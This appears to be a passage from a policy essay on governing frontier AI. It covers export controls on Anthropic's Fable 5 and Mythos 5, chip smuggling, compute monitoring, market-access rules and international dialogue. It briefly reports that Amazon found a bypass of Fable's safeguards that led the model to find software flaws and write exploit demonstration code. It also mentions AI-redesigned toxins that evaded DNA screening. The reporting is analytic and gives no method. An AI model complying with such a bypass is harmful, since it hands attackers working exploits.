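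More recent proposals would make screening a legal duty. The European Commission included such a duty in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, under which the Commerce Department would write binding screening rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Such a law could cover American suppliers that never joined the consortium, but it could affect foreign suppliers mainly through their sales to the United States.

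### The directive against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that made the company withdraw both. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either one, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

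Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a bypass of Fable's safeguards that Amazon had reported. The bypass led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration.

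Whether the two models would have passed the foreign-availability test depends on which abilities one compares. The table applies the four conditions to encryption in 1999, the ability Amazon demonstrated in Fable, and the full hacking ability of Mythos.

| Condition | Strong encryption, 1999 | What Amazon got from Fable | Mythos 5 without Fable's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtainable by the country concerned | Yes | Yes | No known equivalent |
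| From a non-US source | Yes, at least 167 products | Yes, Kimi K2.7 | No |
| In sufficient quantity | Yes, for software that anyone can copy | Yes, for a model that anyone can download | No |
| Of comparable quality | Yes, on average | Yes, on Anthropic's tests | No |
| Result | Passes, but Clinton had exempted encryption | Passes | Fails |

The comparison for Fable rests on tests by Anthropic, which badly wanted the directive lifted. Anthropic's first statement also relied partly on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That was a reasonable answer to the claim that Fable was unusually dangerous, but it would not count as foreign availability, because OpenAI is American. The later result for Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 is the relevant one. If that result is right, a foreign attacker could get from Moonshot whatever the directive withheld.

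Mythos, by contrast, is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the best models, which is close to the lag that British testers found in hacking. A control on Mythos could therefore have delayed foreign attackers for some months, much as the closure of two suppliers delayed methamphetamine producers. The legal test is poorly suited to such a short lead. If an exporter had applied in June and the secretary had taken the full four months, open-weight developers might have nearly caught up before he answered.

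The department's power to act as it did was also in doubt. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which, as Lawfare explains, imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The rule about foreign nationals inside the United States was old. *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) listed the release of technology to a foreign national in the country among the kinds of export that encryption companies had to consider. But the department had never treated remote use of a hosted model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department took the view that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests that some legislators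 thought it lacked it.

The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog described as odd. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

The letter's other basis was a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies (reproduced by FindLaw). It allows interim controls on technologies identified through an interagency process. That process must consider foreign development of the technology and whether controls would limit its spread, which is close to a foreign-availability test. In July, however, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the Anthropic controls had not gone through an interagency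 review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

*The Fable Fiasco*, from the think tank R Street Institute, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as goods with serial numbers that officials can trace. This is a good objection to controls on downloaded software, as the history of PGP shows, but it is weaker for a model that customers use through the developer's own servers. Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours, which Zimmermann could never have done with PGP. But it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, so the directive also took Mythos 5 away from the American security teams that were using it to find and repair flaws.

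The directive gave foreign rivals some good publicity. Shares in Z.ai rose by more than 30 per cent on the next trading day. That day the company released GLM-5.2 and told customers that advanced AI should not be subject to sudden withdrawal. Gordon quotes analysts who expected companies and governments to consider non-American models more seriously. There is little evidence that customers switched. Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter, a popular service for reaching many companies' models, in the week before the directive. They were also much cheaper, at $3.48 per million tokens of output for DeepSeek's V4 Pro compared with $50 for Fable 5. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, which would have moved the business to another American company.

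The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026), and allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, which hindered software developers, as the intrusion-software rules had hindered security researchers.

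*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Lutnick attached. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. As with encryption in 2000, officials gave up a ban on foreign sales and received information in return. But the encryption rules were public and applied to every exporter, while these terms bind one company. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet the terms.

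## Ways to reach actors outside the rules

Even when a government can't fine a foreign laboratory or find a hidden one, it can put pressure on the businesses that the laboratory depends on. American officials used this approach against methamphetamine producers when they closed two suppliers of the drug's ingredients. An AI developer needs chips and electricity, and most developers want customers. If a laboratory gets none of these from anyone within the government's reach, officials can negotiate with the state where it operates or help potential victims defend themselves.

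| Remedy | Outsiders it could reach | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Cover companies instead of models | Large domestic developers' uncovered models and activities | The developers |
| Track chips, clusters and cloud customers | Foreign or hidden developers that train large models | Chip makers, cloud companies, foreign officials |
| Set conditions for entering a market | Foreign developers that want to sell there | Customers, and companies that host models |
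| Negotiate with other states | State programmes, and laboratories under a foreign government | The other government |
| Strengthen defences | Anyone, including thieves and users of downloaded models | Software makers, DNA suppliers, hospitals, utilities |

### Covering companies instead of models

Some activity escapes the rules only because legislators wrote them to cover individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules that cover companies instead. In its sample text, the duties apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one.

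They argue that training compute is becoming harder to count. Developers use one model to write training text for the next, restart runs that fail, and may soon let models keep learning after release. A statute would have to specify which of these count toward the total. Small models have also improved. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which was better at programming than many larger models and almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed bill.

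A rule that applies to companies could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or run hundreds of small models in one coordinated system. Because the duties would depend on the company's budget, a developer couldn't avoid them by declining to test for dangerous abilities.

This remedy works best for internal deployment and for models that leading laboratories train below the threshold, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. It does little about smaller developers. A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's takes about 4 million chip-hours, which costs about $8 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company could pay for a hundred such runs and still spend less than $1 billion, although salaries and experiments would use up much of the rest. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately exclude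 start-ups, to spare them the burden and to let regulators concentrate on the largest firms.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, sets thresholds based on both compute and money. An earlier draft set only revenue thresholds, so a well-funded company with no revenue could have trained a frontier model without any duties. Safe Superintelligence, which investors had valued at $32 billion before it had a product, could have been such a company. The July bill has no revenue floor in its lowest tier, so anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a transparency report and report incidents, much as in California.

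The higher tiers still depend partly on revenue. A developer must publish a safety framework, register, and hire an annual auditor once it has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company with no sales would avoid the audits and the register, however much it spent.

### Following the chips

Foreign developers are harder to reach, but many want American-designed chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Ansari points out that these controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and notice when a buyer in a third country passes it on. The controls give officials no way to do either.

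Location checks could help. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested, and a disconnected chip doesn't reply at all. Belfield would combine such features with a register of chips, records of each change of owner and random audits, so that an inspector could look for a chip that had stopped replying.

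Investigators had no such system when they began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that operates data centres. Megaspeed was once part of a Chinese gaming business and became Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. Senator Cotton's office puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at more than $4.6 billion. Bloomberg's reporters found that the imports did not match the capacity of the company's declared data centres.

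According to the official chronology in AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), the US government had been investigating Megaspeed for two years by November 2026. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June its investigators inspected Megaspeed's premises with the Singaporean authorities. In August Nvidia contacted the investigators directly and asked one for a meeting, saying that their superior, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, had allowed it. House Democrats now want to know whether the department let Nvidia interfere. The department's export bureau says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book", and Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance.

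On 1 and 2 December two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel, Tim Teter. The Republican chairman John Moolenaar said their accounts of chip diversion differed and accused the company of a "pattern of disregard" for national security, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia under fire* (2026). The Democrat Gregory Meeks said Huang had acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Huang said in a written statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any, as EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026) reports. Both statements could be true, since other buyers might have diverted the chips.

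On 8 December the Justice Department charged a Chinese executive with helping Megaspeed send chips to China. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse him of financing the servers and using companies he controlled to hide who the servers were for. He is a fugitive, and no court has tested the allegations. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing.

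Whatever the courts decide, the eighteen months between the inspection in Singapore and the December charges were a long time by the standards of AI development. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, $4.6 billion buys about 150,000 chips. If a buyer spending that much secretly sent a tenth of its chips to an unknown developer, the developer would have 15,000, half as many as in the earlier example of a run at California's threshold. The same run would then take 192 days, so the developer could finish almost three in eighteen months.

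Some buyers evidently find smuggling worthwhile, although Nvidia argues that it is a "losing proposition" because the company doesn't service diverted systems, as Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) reports. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The Justice Department alleges smuggling on a far larger scale in a case it brought in March 2026 and expanded with the December charges. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026) values the alleged smuggling at $2.5 billion, which would make it the largest export-control violation in American history.

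Export controls can reduce the total supply of chips even when some are smuggled. Moolenaar, who complains most about smuggling, also wrote a letter crediting the controls with keeping China far behind in aggregate computing power (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). He wrote it because President Trump had just allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*, 2025). A government can therefore weaken its own export controls faster than smugglers can.

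A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve, but the laboratory may still train one very good model. DeepSeek did so with Nvidia's weaker H800 chips. According to a letter from Moolenaar reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek get more performance from them.

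Stricter controls would affect honest buyers too. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators asked the commerce secretary to consider suspending licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and for intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. An honest data centre in Malaysia could be better off with tracked chips than with a ban.

### Cloud customers and computing clusters

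A developer can also rent chips, and the Commerce Department has said in past opinions that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Identity checks would require cloud companies to find out who their large customers are, who owns them and what they want the computers for, much as banks must. Koonin's outsider with "a credit card and a cloud account" would then have to pass these checks.

Cloud companies already hold much of the necessary information because their billing records show which chips a customer uses and for how long. Koonin doubts that outsiders can tell AI training from other work, but Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work.

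Software that detects AI training can be 95 per cent accurate and still produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs are AI training, and that the software classifies 95 per cent of both the training jobs and the others correctly. It flags 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so only about one alarm in six is correct. A cloud company could use the alarms to decide which customers to question, but not to accuse anyone.

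Customers can divide their work between several providers, or move to a foreign one that doesn't ask about it. Ansari describes a proposal in which each provider would count a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers would have to combine their counts to detect a divided job, but competitors in different countries have little reason to share them.

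Requiring large clusters to be registered would place the duty on whoever owns the machines. President Biden's order did this for clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak, a cluster needs about 100,000 chips to reach that threshold, so the 30,000 chips in the earlier example would not have counted. A lower threshold would cover them, along with more universities and weather services.

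Rahman (2026) estimated in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that hidden training would be far cheaper at the EU's threshold than at California's, where the hardware alone would cost billions of dollars. Monitoring inputs therefore seems a reasonable way to find a secret rival to OpenAI, but it seems unlikely to find everyone who could build a model as good as last year's best.

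### Conditions for entering a market

A government can put pressure on a foreign developer that earns money in its market by threatening that income. The EU's AI Act relies on this. A provider based outside the Union must normally appoint a representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market, and the Commission can fine the developer and restrict or withdraw its model. China also uses access to its market this way. It requires a filing before the public launch of a generative AI model, and products must display their filing numbers. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare.

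Conditions on market access are more effective in a larger market, but a developer can always decline to enter. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a new model that could interpret images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Europeans didn't get access to the model, while any risk from its use elsewhere remained.

Free downloads do much more to weaken the threat of a market ban. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for the Qwen models it runs, so barring Alibaba from the American market would cost Alibaba little revenue from those models. Withdrawing a model from sale also doesn't remove the copies already on thousands of computers. The EU exempts many open-source models from the duty to appoint a representative unless they pose systemic risk. The law does not presume that Kimi K2.5 poses such a risk, because the model is below the EU's threshold.

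A government can instead place the duty on the user. In their November 2026 report, the House chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, as Smalley reported. Federal agencies can write such a ban into a contract and check whether the contractor complies. The ban would reduce the risk that a model with a hidden flaw runs part of the power grid.

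Barring federal contractors from using Chinese models would not affect a criminal who has downloaded one and has no federal contract to lose. It would also burden the users it does reach, since DoorDash expects that replacing a Chinese model could take months, and the American open-weight alternatives are less capable. A narrower condition could allow a foreign model if its developer had published safety tests that an American laboratory could repeat. Unlike a ban based on nationality, this would give Moonshot or Alibaba a reason to report.

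### What Washington and Beijing have said

Only other governments can do much about a government's own AI programmes. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

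The incident channel is the easiest of these promises to check. If AI agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American company, the company could use its records to check whether Beijing's report had left anything out. It is almost impossible to verify from outside that humans are involved in military decisions, because an officer might approve each target after a second's glance, and a software update could remove even that step the day after an inspection.

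Limits on training fall in between. Inspectors could probably find the largest data centres, but they would also need to know what the chips inside were doing. Ansari finds that the tools most needed for a treaty are the least developed. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but the counters were designed for debugging, so their readings would be weak evidence if a government wanted to cheat. A secure meter might take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have the meter between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari thinks the meter would only have to reveal tampering, not prevent it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

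Belfield suggests that only countries whose regulation an international agency has certified should be able to import the best chips. This incentive might persuade a country that makes no advanced chips of its own. It would be less persuasive to China, which is developing its own and has been able to buy some of Nvidia's without accepting that condition.

Two writers at the Hoover Institution disagree about whether to pursue AI arms control. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes barely controlled races between companies and between superpowers, and wants a rapid move towards détente based on such control. Koonin replies that nuclear non-proliferation worked only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states, and that the temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more decisive in war.

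Under a more cautious proposal from the think tank IFP, the two governments would use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. IFP cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Koonin's objection is weaker here because preparing to verify an agreement doesn't commit either side to making one. This preparation has to start years before any agreement that depends on secure meters.

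### Preparing for what escapes

Koonin would rather strengthen society's defences than restrain AI development. A repaired server resists both lone criminals and foreign armies, even if its owner doesn't know which is attacking. In *The White House Unblocks AI Development*, Koonin (2026) prefers the executive order Trump signed in June to the more ambitious one Trump had withdrawn. The signed order set up voluntary testing and told agencies to strengthen defences against advanced AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal rules, also proposes a government-wide resilience strategy for computing, biological defence and cybersecurity, according to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

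Some defences work without reports from AI developers. A hospital should keep offline copies of its records, and a water company should be able to run its pumps by hand, whatever the latest model can do. Both precautions also help in a fire or a power cut.

Patching depends much more on information, because defenders can't fix everything at once. Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 known software flaws and enough staff to fix 100 a month, and a new model can exploit 150 of the flaws. If the staff work in random order, those 150 will wait about five months on average to be fixed. If the staff learn from a report which kind of flaw the model exploits, they can fix all 150 in six weeks, with an average wait of about three weeks. These numbers are invented, but real security teams also have to choose what to fix first. A report that only described the model as "capable in cybersecurity" would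 not help them choose.

DNA suppliers that screen orders have a similar need, because they can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. Koonin warns that AI can help design new sequences that screening databases might not recognise. In 2023, researchers led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They told DNA suppliers in confidence, helped write a fix, and published the work only in October 2025. Leading AI executives have signed an open letter calling for stricter rules on DNA sequences, but Koonin notes that it doesn't address whether biosecurity rules should also apply to AI companies.

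Defenders can also learn from outside testers, from victims and from their own use of the best models, though seldom before a model is released. Whether developers' reports lead to useful action depends partly on how governments respond. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted standard process for evaluating these risks and no proportionate remedies, so officials turn to emergency export controls and private pressure. When officials did this in June, security teams lost access to a model they were using to find flaws.

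Money is the other constraint. Some of the organisations most in need of protection, such as small hospitals and rural water companies, have few technicians and old equipment. A water company can learn from a precise warning which pump controller to replace, but it may still need someone else to pay for the new one.
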